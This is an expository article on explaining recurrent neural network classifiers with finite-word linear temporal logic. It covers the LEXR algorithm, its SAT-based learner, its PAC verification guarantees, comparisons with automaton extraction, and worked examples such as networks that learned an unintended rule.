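# Explaining recurrent neural network decisions with linear temporal logic: what the formalism can and cannot express

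## Recurrent classifiers and the logic used to describe them

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one element at a time, where an element might be a character or a protocol message. After each element, it updates its state, a vector of numbers that holds what the network retains of the sequence so far. Engineers use RNNs for time series prediction, speech recognition and robot control. If a classifier turns the final state into a yes or a no, the network and classifier together accept or reject every possible sequence, and we can look for a rule that describes the accepted ones.

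Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about the order of events, is one candidate for writing such a rule. For example, the formula G(a → X b) means that every a is immediately followed by a b. *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (Ghosh and Neider, 2020) presented LEXR, an algorithm that searches for a formula describing a trained network's decisions. The search works very well for some networks. For others, no formula can exist, or one exists but the algorithm runs out of time before finding it, or the formula it returns is hard to read.

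### What the network computes

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a word is a finite sequence of symbols, and a language is any set of words. Each symbol enters the network as a vector, usually a "one-hot" vector with a 1 in the coordinate that belongs to the symbol and 0 everywhere else. The recurrent part of the network is a function g that takes the current state s and the next symbol a and returns the new state:

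s' = g(s, a)

The computation starts from a fixed state, typically the vector of zeros, and applies g once for every symbol of the word. A classifier f then maps the final state to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, call the combination an RNN-acceptor. If g*(u) stands for the state that the network reaches after the whole word u, the language of the acceptor R is

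L(R) = { u : f(g*(u)) = 1 }

So only the state after the last symbol counts towards the verdict. (Ghosh and Neider's text at one point attaches the word "accept" to class 0, but their definition of the language uses class 1, as here.)

Together, g and f determine every decision the network makes, but in practice a reader learns very little from them. A network small enough to check by hand shows why. Suppose the alphabet consists of a and b, and the state is a single number that starts at 0. The symbol a sets the number to 1, b multiplies it by 0.9, and the classifier accepts if the final number is above 0.5. On the word abb, the state runs through 0, 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so the network accepts.

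On words of up to seven symbols, this network accepts exactly those that contain an a, so someone who tests only such words will conclude that this rule describes the whole language. The rule fails on the eight-symbol word abbbbbbb, which the network rejects because the final state is 0.9⁷, or about 0.478. The language is the set of words with an a among the last seven symbols. This follows from the numbers 0.9 and 0.5, but a reader has to compute powers of 0.9 to see it, even though the network's state is a single number and its update rule fits in a sentence.

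Trained networks are much harder to interpret. The networks in Ghosh and Neider's experiments were small, with three layers and ten hidden units, but Weiss and colleagues say that networks in practical use have state vectors of hundreds to thousands of values. Training does not give any single coordinate a meaning, and it does not limit the number of different states. Weiss and colleagues observe that an RNN-acceptor amounts to a deterministic state machine with possibly infinitely many states. Even the toy network has infinitely many possible states (1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on), although its decisions depend only on how long ago the last a occurred.

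High test accuracy does not show that a recurrent network has learned the intended language. Weiss and colleagues trained networks to 100% accuracy on both the training and the test words of simple languages, then found words outside those sets that some of the networks misclassified. These networks had learned a different language from the intended one, which is why an explanation has to describe the language the network learned.

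### Linear temporal logic on finite words

Linear temporal logic comes from program verification. The classical theory of program correctness dealt with programs that take an input, compute and halt. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, wanted to cover operating systems and other programs that are not supposed to halt and are correct if they eventually respond to every request. He used two operators, F ("it will be that") and G ("henceforth always"), and wrote this property as G(p → F q), which means that whenever p is true, q will be true at that moment or later. Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, calls Pnueli's paper the "big bang" for the application of temporal logic to program correctness, and traces the operators to the philosopher Arthur Prior, who worked out a logic of tense in the 1950s partly because of his interest in free will and divine foreknowledge.

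The modern version takes X ("next") and U ("until") as its basic temporal operators and defines F and G from them. Its grammar is short:

φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Any symbol a of the alphabet is a formula, and negation, "or", "next" and "until" build larger formulas from smaller ones. Pnueli and Vardi evaluate formulas on infinite sequences, which suits an operating system. A classifier receives words that end. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examined what changes when the same formulas apply to finite sequences, and Ghosh and Neider adopt that reading. For a word u with n symbols, n being at least 1, and a position i between 1 and n:

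- a is true at i if the symbol at position i is a.
- ¬φ is true at i if φ is false at i.
- φ ∨ ψ is true at i if φ is true at i or ψ is true at i.
- X φ is true at i if i < n and φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at i if there is a position j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, where ψ is true, and φ is true at every position from i up to j − 1.

A word satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1, and the formula's language is the set of words that satisfy it. A network also defines a language, so we can ask whether a formula and a network define the same one.

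The remaining symbols are abbreviations. ⊤ is a formula that is always true, and ⊥ is one that is always false. ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then") are defined from ¬ and ∨ in the usual way. F φ abbreviates ⊤ U φ and means that φ is true at some position from here on. G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ and means that φ is true at every position from here on. In verification, several atomic statements can be true at the same moment (a request is pending and a printer is busy), but a word has exactly one symbol at each position, so a ∧ b is false everywhere if a and b are different symbols.

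The table shows how the clauses work together to evaluate G(a → X b) on the words cab and aba over the alphabet {a, b, c}.

| Word | Position | Symbol | X b | a → X b | G(a → X b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cab | 1 | c | false | true | true |
| cab | 2 | a | true | true | true |
| cab | 3 | b | false | true | true |
| aba | 1 | a | true | true | false |
| aba | 2 | b | false | true | false |
| aba | 3 | a | false | false | false |

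It is easiest to fill in each column from the last position backwards. In cab, the implication a → X b is true at positions 1 and 3 simply because the symbol there is not a, and true at position 2 because the next symbol is b. It therefore holds everywhere and the word satisfies the formula. In aba the first a causes no trouble. The second a stands at position 3, where i < n fails, so X b is false, the implication is false, and G, which needs the implication to hold at every position, is false from position 1 onwards. No word that ends in a can satisfy this formula. (Ghosh and Neider describe the same procedure for checking a word by machine: a table with one entry for each position and each part of the formula.)

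X is false at the last position only by convention. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, distinguishes a strong next, which is false at the end of a word, from a weak next, which is true there. Under the weak reading, aba would satisfy the formula, which would then mean that any letter immediately following an a is a b. *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (2023), a file format for temporal specifications, uses X for the weak operator and X[!] for the strong one, so copying a formula from one tool into another can change its meaning. On infinite sequences, ¬X b and X ¬b are equivalent. With the strong next, X b and X ¬b are both false at the end of a finite word, so the equivalence fails, as *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) notes.

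On a finite word, the formula ¬X⊤ ("there is no next position") is true only at the last position, so it can be used to identify the end of the word. Finiteness also changes what some familiar formulas mean. On an infinite sequence, the usual setting in verification textbooks, G F a requires infinitely many a's. On a finite word, F a must also hold at the last position, which has no later positions, so G F a means only that the word ends in a. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that F G a means the same thing on finite words.

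### From formulas to English

Ghosh and Neider chose LTL partly because it translates easily into plain English. The claim is fair for formulas with one or two temporal operators, as these six common patterns show.

| Pattern | Formula | In English | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | F a | There is an a somewhere. | cca | cbc |
| Absence | G ¬a | There is no a. | cbc | cca |
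| Order | F(a ∧ F b) | There is an a with a b somewhere after it. | acb | bca |
| Immediate response | G(a → X b) | A b comes directly after every a. | cab | acb |
| Eventual response | G(a → F b) | After every a there is a b sooner or later. | aacb | aba |
| Until | a U b | The word begins with a's, possibly none, and then a b. | aabc | acb |

Reading these formulas as ordinary English would mislead in a couple of places. Both response formulas accept ccc, because a condition on every a is trivially true of a word that contains no a. The formula a U b requires a b to occur, so it rejects aaa, although English speakers can say somebody "waited until dark" without much thought about whether night fell. It also accepts any word that begins with b, even though no a comes before it, and it doesn't restrict what follows the first b.

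### Finite automata

Researchers described recurrent networks with automata before anyone tried temporal logic on them. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states, including one start state and some accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol. It reads a word once from left to right and accepts it if it ends in an accepting state. A regular language is one that some DFA recognises.

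The automaton for G(a → X b) can be drawn as three circles in a row. The left circle is the start state, and its double outline marks it as accepting. Arrows for b and c loop back to it, and an arrow for a leads to the middle circle, where the next symbol must be b. From the middle circle, an arrow for b returns to the left circle, and arrows for a and c lead to the right circle, which has no outgoing arrows. The symbols of cab lead to the left, middle and left circles in turn, so the automaton accepts the word. The symbols of aba lead to the middle, left and middle circles, and the automaton rejects the word because the middle circle is not accepting, which agrees with the table above.

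The toy network with the factor 0.9 also has a DFA, even though the network itself has infinitely many states. Eight states are enough for the DFA. Seven are accepting states that record how many symbols ago the last a occurred, from zero to six, and the eighth is a rejecting state that covers all other cases.

DFAs can describe every regular language, whereas LTL formulas can describe only some of them. Ghosh and Neider still argue for formulas because an automaton describes how to compute a language but not what the language is. De Giacomo and Vardi similarly suspect that LTL is popular because people perceive automata and regular expressions as too procedural. This objection is hardly convincing for an automaton with three states, since many people would find its diagram as clear as the formula. It is more convincing for automata too large to read. Ghosh and Neider report that extraction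 methods tend to produce automata with hundreds of states and transitions, and Weiss and colleagues mention more than 30,000 states for some networks when their method runs without a limit.

### Kinds of explanation

LTL formulas can be used in more than one kind of explanation. Lutz and Neider (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning via Linear Temporal Logic*, distinguish post hoc explanation, which analyses a trained network's decisions without changing the network, from inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough to read directly. They propose a model of the second kind, in which an algorithm learns a minimal LTL formula for each class directly from labelled sequences and the formulas do the classifying. These formulas cannot misrepresent the model because they are the model, but Lutz and Neider concede that simple models in general may generalise less well than neural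 networks. LEXR works post hoc, so the network still makes the decisions and the formula may not match them.

A global explanation covers the network's behaviour on all words and a local one only a part of them. Local usually means the neighbourhood of one particular input. Ghosh and Neider argue that what counts as the surroundings of a sequence depends on the application, and so they let the user pick the region with another LTL formula, the query. Given a network R and a query ψ, the task is to find a formula φ with

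L(φ) = L(R) ∩ L(ψ)

Suppose a network accepts the words made only of a's and the words made only of b's, and the query is F a. The right answer is G a, because among the words that contain an a, the network accepts only those made entirely of a's. A global formula would have to cover the b's as well. Queries are useful mainly because a global formula may have to be enormous if the network behaves very differently in different parts of its input space. However, a word can make the answer false even though the network accepts it. For example, G a is false of bbb, which the network accepts, because the formula has to exclude every word outside the query, whatever the network does with it.

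Two networks can accept the same words but compute their answers differently. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025), a study of the formal languages that transformers can recognise, uses the standard definition, by which two recognisers are equivalent if and only if they have the same language. Equivalent recognisers can therefore work very differently inside. Suppose we replace the toy network with one where a sets the state to 7, b subtracts 1 until the state reaches 0, and the classifier accepts any state above 0. This network counts down where the earlier one decays, but it accepts exactly the same words. The formula F(a ∧ ¬X⁷⊤), where X⁷ stands for seven X's in a row, is true when some a has fewer than seven symbols after it, and it is correct for both networks. No formula about input words could tell them apart.

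Ghosh and Neider state that they explain input-output behaviour, not internal workings. Extracted automata also describe only input-output behaviour, even though the method of Weiss and colleagues inspects the network's state vectors to build them. Weiss and colleagues aim for an automaton that classifies sequences in an "observably equivalent" manner. An LTL formula can therefore let someone predict a decision or notice that the network has learned the wrong rule, but it does not show which weights an engineer would have to change.

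### Three measures

The most obvious measure of a post hoc formula's quality is fidelity, the share of test words on which the formula and the network agree. Ghosh and Neider call this accuracy, which is easy to confuse with the network's accuracy on its task. A formula can agree perfectly with a network that is wrong. When there is a query, agreement means that a word satisfies the formula if and only if it satisfies the query and the network accepts it. If few test words meet both conditions, the formula ⊥, which rejects every word, has high fidelity without describing anything.

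Fidelity also depends heavily on the distribution of the test words, so a fidelity figure means little unless that distribution is reported. For example, the formula F a agrees with the toy network on about 99.2% of random twenty-symbol words when a and b are equally likely, because few of those words end in seven b's. When a occurs with probability one tenth, such endings are common, and agreement drops to about 64%.

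The second measure is formula size, the number of distinct subformulas. The formula a ∨ X a has size three: a, X a and the whole. G(a → X b) has size five, for a, b, X b, the implication and the whole. This count treats G and → as single operators. The same formula written in the basic grammar has size nine, so sizes from two papers are comparable only if both use the same counting rule. A repeated subformula counts once, so a formula can be much longer than its size suggests. Small size trades off against fidelity. F a has size two, while F(a ∧ ¬X⁷⊤), which matches the toy network on every word, has size twelve.

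The third measure, whether a reader understands the formula, is the ultimate goal, but no program can compute it. Ghosh and Neider use size instead, on the principle that smaller formulas are easier to understand, and they admit that there is no agreed definition of interpretability. Lutz and Neider appeal to Occam's razor for the same purpose. Neither paper reports a test with readers, and small formulas may still be misread. For example, the formula a U b has size three, and De Giacomo and Vardi define the operator correctly in their formal semantics, but the English sentence they use to introduce it reverses the two sides.

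## A network that looks for one symbol: how a formula is obtained

Ghosh and Neider trained their simplest network on the language of F a. Over the alphabet {a, b, c}, the network should accept every word that contains an a and reject all others. We know this rule in advance, so we can check at each step how close LEXR has come to it. LEXR is not given the rule. It can run the network on any word and record whether the network accepts it, but it does not use the weights or the state vectors.

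Suppose the user enters the query F b, which asks how the network treats words that contain a b. The target is

L(φ) = L(network) ∩ L(F b)

If the network learned its rule perfectly, this is the set of words that contain both an a and a b, and F a ∧ F b is a correct answer. A user can also query the negation of a requirement and hope for the answer ⊥, which would mean that the network accepts no word that violates the requirement. Mayr, Visca and Yovine do the same with automata in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* by approximating the intersection of the network's language with the complement of a property.

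### The loop

LEXR consists of a learner and a verifier. The learner keeps a collection of labelled words, called the sample, and proposes a smallest formula φ that fits it, called the conjecture. The verifier then draws random words and checks, for each word u, whether the network accepts u, whether u satisfies the query ψ, and whether u satisfies φ.

A word on which the conjecture is wrong is a counterexample. The verifier passes it to the learner with the correct label, which is 1 if the network accepts the word and the query is true of it, and 0 otherwise. The learner adds it to the sample and looks for a new conjecture. If a batch of random words contains no counterexample, LEXR returns the current conjecture as its explanation. The learner works only from labelled words and has no direct access to the network or the query.

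The table shows the first five rounds of an invented run for the query F b, with a network that learned F a perfectly. Each conjecture is a smallest formula that fits the words collected so far.

| Round | Conjecture | Counterexample | Network accepts it? | Contains a b? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊥ | cab | yes | yes | 1 |
| 2 | c | cbc | no | yes | 0 |
| 3 | F a | ac | yes | no | 0 |
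| 4 | X a | bca | yes | yes | 1 |
| 5 | X F a | abc | yes | yes | 1 |

The sample is so small that the early conjectures fit it by chance. In round 2 the learner has only the word cab, labelled 1, and the formula c ("the word begins with c") fits it as well as any other formula of size one. In round 3 the learner happens to propose the rule that the network follows, but the verifier still refutes it because ac contains no b and so lies outside the query. In round 4 the only formula of size two that fits all three words is X a ("the second symbol is an a"). The conjecture in round 5 means that an a occurs somewhere after the first position, which misclassifies abc.

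Such a run must end if some formula of size k describes the target exactly. That formula fits every sample, so the learner never proposes a larger one. There are only finitely many formulas of size k or less over a finite alphabet, and the learner cannot propose a refuted one again, because its counterexample stays in the sample. This argument gives no useful estimate of the running time, since the number of candidates grows enormously with k. If no correct formula exists, the loop may run forever.

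### How the learner finds a smallest formula

The learner adapts an algorithm from *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018). Some formula always fits the sample. For each pair of a word labelled 1 and a word labelled 0, we can state how they differ at some position, then combine these statements with "and" and "or". The resulting formula is correct on the sample but useless as an explanation, because it is little more than a list of the data. Neider and Gavran therefore look for a smallest formula.

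The learner turns the search into a series of problems for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values that make a propositional formula true. For each size n, the learner writes a propositional formula that has a solution exactly when some LTL formula of that size fits the sample, and it can read the LTL formula off the solution. Neider and Gavran try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In LEXR's version, the propositional formula for n covers all LTL formulas of size at most n, so the learner can find the smallest n that works by binary search.

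The propositional variables describe an LTL formula that is not yet known. Its n subformulas are nodes numbered from 1 to n. Node n is the whole formula, and every node has a higher number than its parts.

- x(i, λ) is true if node i carries the label λ, which can be a symbol such as a or an operator such as F.
- left(i, j) and right(i, j) are true if node j is the left or right part of node i.
- y(i, u, t) is true if the subformula at node i is true at position t of the word u.

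One group of constraints makes sure that the nodes form a proper formula. Every node has exactly one label, every node except node 1 has exactly one left and one right part with lower numbers (the solver's choice has no effect where the label needs fewer parts), and node 1 is a symbol or a constant. A further group encodes the semantics. If node i has the label F and node j as its part, for example, then for every word u with m symbols and every position t,

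y(i, u, t) ↔ y(j, u, t) ∨ y(j, u, t + 1) ∨ … ∨ y(j, u, m)

For X, the constraint is y(i, u, t) ↔ y(j, u, t + 1) at every position before the last, and y(i, u, m) is false. Ghosh and Neider had to adapt this constraint because Neider and Gavran wrote their algorithm for infinite words that end in a repeating part, where X at the end of the stored word refers to the start of the repetition. Finally, for each word u in the sample, y(n, u, 1) must be true if u has label 1 and false if it has label 0.

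At the start of round 3, the sample has cab labelled 1 and cbc labelled 0. There is no solution for n = 1 because both words begin with c, so any single symbol or constant has the same value at position 1 of both, but their labels differ. For n = 2, the solver can label node 1 with a and node 2 with F. The table gives the values of y, with 1 for true.

| Node | Label | Values at positions 1, 2, 3 of cab | Values at positions 1, 2, 3 of cbc |
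|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | F | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Node 2 is true at position 1 of cab and false at position 1 of cbc, as the labels require, so the learner returns F a. It could also have returned X a, because with X at node 2, the values for cab are 1, 0, 0 and those for cbc are still all 0. Neider and Gavran's method can return any of the smallest formulas that fit the labels, though some may be clearer to readers than others.

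The number of propositional variables grows with the square of n and with n times the total length of the sample words. The size of the propositional formula grows with n³ and with the cube of the word length, so doubling either can make it about eight times larger, and the solver's running time may grow much faster. In Neider and Gavran's experiments, the learner often ran out of time once the sample words had a total length of more than about 2,000 symbols, or about 200 words of ten symbols each. They also offer a faster variant that solves many small samples and combines the results in a decision tree, but its formulas were 1.41 times larger on average. LEXR uses the slower algorithm because it returns a smallest formula. LEXR's samples are short, since they contain only counterexamples and not every word that the verifier has drawn, so the size of the learned formula is a more serious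 limit than the length of the samples.

### How many words the verifier needs

No finite number of tests can show that a formula and a network agree on every word. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, showed what random tests can achieve instead. She started with a learner that asks a teacher whether its conjecture equals the unknown set and receives a counterexample if it does not. Human experts can hardly be expected to answer such a question correctly, so she replaced each question with a batch of random examples and calculated how large the batches must be. Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, used this kind of test to extract automata from networks, and Ghosh and Neider applied it to formulas.

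Let D be the probability distribution from which the verifier draws its words, and let the error of a conjecture be the probability that a word from D is a counterexample. The user chooses two numbers: ε, the error that is still tolerable, and δ, the tolerable risk that LEXR returns a formula with a larger error. In round i the verifier draws

r_i = ⌈(1/ε)(i ln 2 − ln δ)⌉

words, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For ε = δ = 0.05, the values that Ghosh and Neider used, that makes 74 words in round 1, 88 in round 2 and 199 in round 10. Each further round adds about 14 words.

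The formula comes from bounding the probability that a bad conjecture, one with an error of at least ε, passes the test. Each random word reveals the error with probability at least ε, so the conjecture passes r independent words with probability at most (1 − ε)^r. For a single test with ε = 0.05, 59 words would bring this below 5%. But LEXR may test many conjectures, and each test is another chance to accept a bad one. Ten tests that each carried a 5% risk could together let a bad conjecture pass about 40% of the time.

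The batches therefore grow, so that the risk halves from round to round. Inserting r_i gives

(1 − ε)^(r_i) ≤ e^(−ε·r_i) ≤ e^(−(i ln 2 − ln δ)) = δ/2^i

In round 1 the risk is at most δ/2, in round 2 at most δ/4, and so on. The union bound, a basic rule of probability, states that the chance of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their chances. The risk that a bad conjecture passes in any round is therefore at most

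δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ

This is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned formula is wrong on less than a fraction ε of the words drawn from D. The calculation requires fresh words in every round because the learner builds each conjecture from earlier counterexamples, and the conjecture would automatically pass a test on those same words.

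The batches are larger than they need to be. Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020) proved in *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning* that any series of risks works as long as its sum is at most δ, and that the batches then need to grow only with the logarithm of i. With a risk of δ/(i(i + 1)) in round i, for example, round 10 takes 151 words instead of 199. The saving would hardly matter for LEXR on this network, because the learner takes most of the time.

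### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee applies only if the loop stops by itself. Ghosh and Neider state without qualification in their theorem that LEXR computes a formula with the guarantee, but their proof assumes that LEXR returns a formula, and they point out in the same section that it may never do so. In practice they set a time limit and, if the loop reaches it, take the last conjecture, which has just failed its test.

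A failed test still carries some information. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out how much. If k of the r words in a batch are counterexamples, then the probability of such a result for a conjecture with an error above ε is less than

C(r, k) · e^(−ε(r − k))

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of r. With one counterexample among the 199 words of round 10 and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 0.01, so the conjecture is very probably good enough even though it failed. With two counterexamples the bound is 1.04, which is no use as a probability. We can then keep the confidence at 95% and ask for a weaker ε instead. Two counterexamples in round 10 still support an error below about 6.6%. If the conjecture is wrong on half the words, however, even this bound exceeds 1. Ghosh and Neider met such values in their experiments and evaluated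 unfinished explanations on a separate test set instead.

The guarantee also holds only for the distribution D. The theorem covers any distribution, provided that the verifier samples from the same one throughout, but Ghosh and Neider do not say which one they used. The choice can determine which formula LEXR returns. If D produced only twenty-symbol words with a, b and c equally likely, fewer than one in a thousand would lack an a or a b. For the query F b, the formula ⊤, which accepts everything, would then pass the 74 tests of round 1 about 96% of the time. It would satisfy the guarantee, but the user would learn nothing from it about what the network looks for. An empty explanation can pass in the same way if few words satisfy the query. LEXR evidently drew enough words without an a or a b in the experiment, because it found the right formula.

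Finally, the guarantee concerns an average over random words. A network may misbehave on a word that D almost never produces, and a batch of a few hundred words is unlikely to contain it.

### Results for F(a)

The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory) with three layers and ten hidden units. An LSTM is a recurrent network with special units that help it retain information over long sequences. The classifier compared the network's output with a threshold of 0.5. Ghosh and Neider generated 6,000 random words, trained the network on 80% of them and tested it on the rest, of which it classified more than 99.9% correctly. They ran LEXR 250 times for each query, with a limit of 400 seconds per run, and measured the accuracy of the explanations on separate test words.

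For comparison, they adapted Mayr and Yovine's automaton method to handle queries. The table gives averages for four queries. The automaton method timed out on ⊥.

| Query | LEXR's formula | Formula size | Accuracy | Time | Automaton states | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | F a | 2.0 | 100% | 3.09 s | 2.0 | 100% | 0.29 s |
| ⊥ | ⊥ | 1.0 | 100% | 0.86 s | 80.9 | 44.7% | time-out |
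| F b | F a ∧ F b | 5.0 | 100% | 13.48 s | 27.3 | 98.5% | 218.21 s |
| F ¬b | F a | 2.0 | 100% | 3.06 s | 2.0 | 100% | 0.28 s |

For the query ⊤, LEXR explains the whole language and returns F a, the rule on which Ghosh and Neider trained the network. It also returns F a for the query F ¬b ("some symbol is not a b"), because any word with an a satisfies that query.

For F b, the learner took 11.1 of the 13.5 seconds and the verifier 2.4. The verifier drew about 1,400 words in total. Ten full batches contain 1,366 words, so a typical run probably needed about ten conjectures, or somewhat more if the verifier often stopped partway through a batch.

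Ghosh and Neider tried eleven queries on this network, and LEXR averaged 100% accuracy on every one, with an average running time of at most 16 seconds. This accuracy is better than guaranteed, since with δ = 0.05 about 12 of 250 runs could have returned a formula with an error of 5% or more. But the eleven queries are less varied than they look. For example, F(a U b) is equivalent to F b, because a single b satisfies a U b, and a U b cannot be true without one. LEXR correctly gave the same answer to both.

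Formulas of the same size can differ in clarity. For the query F ¬a, LEXR returned F a ∧ (a U ¬a). Here a U ¬a means that the word begins with zero or more a's followed by a different symbol. This is true exactly when the word contains a symbol other than a, so the whole formula is equivalent to F a ∧ F ¬a. Both formulas have size five, so selecting by size does not favor the plainer one.

The comparison with automata is less convincing than it looks in the table. The language of F a ∧ F b has an automaton with only four states, which record whether the word so far contains neither symbol, only an a, only a b, or both. The average of 27.3 states is therefore due to the extraction method, not to automata in general. No word satisfies the query ⊥, so the correct automaton has a single rejecting state whatever the network does, yet the method produced 80.9 states on average and was wrong on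 more than half of the test words. In this table the method did perfectly on ⊤ and F ¬b, where the query removes nothing from the network's language, and did badly on the two queries that do remove something. The problem is probably how Ghosh and Neider adapted the method to queries. On the global question, with the query ⊤, it gave a perfect two-state answer about ten times faster than LEXR.

The prototype also depends on automata. To simplify the programming, Ghosh and Neider translated each formula into an automaton and ran the word through it, rather than checking the word with a table of positions and subformulas.

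### From the formula to a single decision

We can use the semantics of LTL to explain, in terms of positions, why the network accepted a particular word. For example, the network accepts cacb, and the explanation F a ∧ F b is true of this word because it has an a at position 2 and a b at position 4. We can call these positions witnesses, since each one is enough to make its part of the formula true. The formula remains true if we replace the two c's with any other symbols.

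The rejection of a word such as ccbcb has to be explained differently, because no single symbol is responsible for it. F b has witnesses at positions 3 and 5, but F a has none, which we can establish only by checking all five positions. We can also use the formula to find out how to reverse the rejection. Changing any one of the five symbols to an a is enough, because at least one b always remains. By contrast, a single position can show that a formula beginning with G is false.

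The formula is also false for some words that the network accepts but that don't satisfy the query, such as acc. Anyone using the formula to explain a rejection should therefore first check that the word satisfies the query. Running the network on the word is also sensible, because the PAC guarantee allows the formula and the network to disagree on some words.

Even when they agree, the witnesses do not show which symbol the network relied on. In caab, the a at position 2 or the one at position 3 can serve as the witness for F a. The network might set an internal value at the first a and ignore the next, let each a overwrite the last, or add them up. Experiments on the input can't distinguish these designs, because replacing one of the two a's leaves the verdict unchanged in all three cases.

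### Networks built from temporal rules

Temporal logic can correspond much more closely to the inside of a network if the network is built from temporal rules. In *Learning and Representing Temporal Knowledge in Recurrent Networks*, Borges, Garcez and Lamb (2011) translated a set of such rules into a NARX network, a recurrent network made by feeding an ordinary feedforward network its earlier inputs and outputs through delay units. Each rule has a hidden neuron that activates if all the rule's conditions are true, and each conclusion has an output neuron that activates if at least one of its rules applies. They proved that the resulting network computes what the rules imply.

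Their method could build a network for our example by hand, using two rules for "an a has occurred so far". The first rule makes the statement true if the current symbol is an a, which the network reads from the input. The second makes it true if it was true one step ago, which the network reads from the output neuron's previous value through a delay unit. We could then identify the neuron that stores whether an a has occurred, which is information that LEXR's formula leaves out.

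But training can change the weights, so the original rules may not describe the trained network. To recover rules after training, Borges and colleagues feed inputs to the network and record transitions, each consisting of a state, an input and the next state, rather than reading the weights. They discard rare or uncertain transitions and turn the rest into rules, merging those that differ only in an irrelevant condition. Like LEXR, this method analyses the network from outside, but its results are easier to connect with the network because the recurrent neurons stand for named variables.

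Their test case was a pump that controls the water level in a mine. Three variables recorded whether the methane level was critical, whether the water was high and whether the pump was on. They trained a network that contained no rules on 1,000 input-output patterns, and the rules they extracted resembled the ones that had generated the patterns. They then added a safety requirement, that the pump must never be on while the water is high and the methane critical:

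G ¬(methane critical ∧ water high ∧ pump on)

A model checker, a program that tests whether a system description satisfies a temporal formula, found a sequence of signals that violated the requirement. Borges and colleagues turned this sequence into a training example with the pump off at the end, retrained the network, extracted new rules and checked again. After three such counterexamples, the extracted rules satisfied the requirement.

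LEXR also uses counterexamples in a loop, but it corrects the formula and leaves the network unchanged, whereas the pump study corrects the network to fit a formula the engineers chose in advance. The study's final check, however, was applied to the extracted rules, so its result holds for the network only if the extraction was faithful. Borges and colleagues themselves describe extraction as the bottleneck of the approach, perhaps even more so for recurrent networks than for others.

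## Email addresses: formulas that reveal what the network got wrong

LEXR returned F a for a network that had learned F a. Ghosh and Neider also trained networks that failed to learn the intended rule, although the test results did not show this. For such a network, LEXR may return a formula that an engineer does not expect, which is a useful warning. But the unexpected formula is easy to overinterpret, and the PAC guarantee covers less than it seems to.

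### An a without its b

One network was supposed to learn G(a → X b), "every a is immediately followed by a b", over the alphabet {a, b, c}. In Ghosh and Neider's test, the network classified all 1,200 words correctly, so with the query ⊤ LEXR should have returned this formula, which has size five. It returned one of size seven:

G(X(c U b) U (b ∨ c))

At a position with a b or a c, the outer U holds immediately. At a position with an a, X(c U b) must hold, so the a must be followed by zero or more c's and then a b. The symbol after the a is then a b or a c, which satisfies the outer U. The formula is therefore equivalent to G(a → X(c U b)), which also has size seven but is much easier to read. Unlike the intended rule, it allows c's between an a and its b.

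The verifier had found this word, which the network accepts:

abcabacbccbbbabcbcbcbcbbccbbcccbcc

The word has 34 symbols and four a's. Three of the a's are directly followed by a b, but the one at position 6 is followed by a c, so the word violates G(a → X b). This one word proves that the network did not learn its rule. Anyone can repeat the check because the published code, *LEXR*, includes the trained models.

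The formula implies much more than the word proves. It implies that the network accepts acb, accb, acccb and so on, and that it rejects aab. Ghosh and Neider do not report trying such words, but they give LEXR's answers to other queries about the same network, and those answers contradict the formula. The table gives these answers in simplified form.

| Query | LEXR's answer, simplified | What must follow an a | acb | aab | The 34-symbol word |
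|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | G(a → X(c U b)) | any number of c's, then b | accept | reject | accept |
| F a | F a ∧ G(a → (a U b)) | any number of a's, then b | reject | accept | reject |
| X b | X b ∧ G(a → X b) | b | outside the query | outside the query | reject |

All three answers should agree on words that satisfy all three queries. The 34-symbol word satisfies all three, because it contains an a and its second symbol is a b. The network accepts it, so the answers for F a and X b both misclassify it. The answers for ⊤ and F a disagree on acb and aab.

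Yet Ghosh and Neider state that the verifier certified all the explanations for this network. This can happen because words that satisfy any of these rules are rare. Suppose the verifier draws words of thirty symbols, with a, b and c equally likely. The answers for ⊤ and F a then differ on only about 2.2% of words, since nearly every word has an a that breaks both rules. With ε = 0.05, both formulas can pass. On ten-symbol words they would differ on 17.6%, so they could not both be within 5% of the network. The guarantee therefore does not establish what the network accepts after an a, which is the one thing the user wanted to know.

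### Addresses that begin with a digit

The second network was supposed to recognise simple email addresses. A valid address consists of a letter, any number of letters and digits, an @, at least one letter or digit, a dot, and at least one letter. Ghosh and Neider reduced the characters to four symbols: p for any letter, m for any digit, @, and ∘ for the dot. For example, kim7@uni.de becomes pppm@ppp∘pp.

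The network classified 99.97% of about 3,800 random test words correctly, making only one mistake. This is less impressive if the test words were uniformly random, because a network that rejected every word would then score at least 99.75%. Only 10 of the 4,096 possible six-symbol words (0.24%) are valid addresses, and the share is even lower at every other length. Weiss and colleagues avoided this problem in their own email experiment by using a special function to generate valid addresses, which made up half of their test words.

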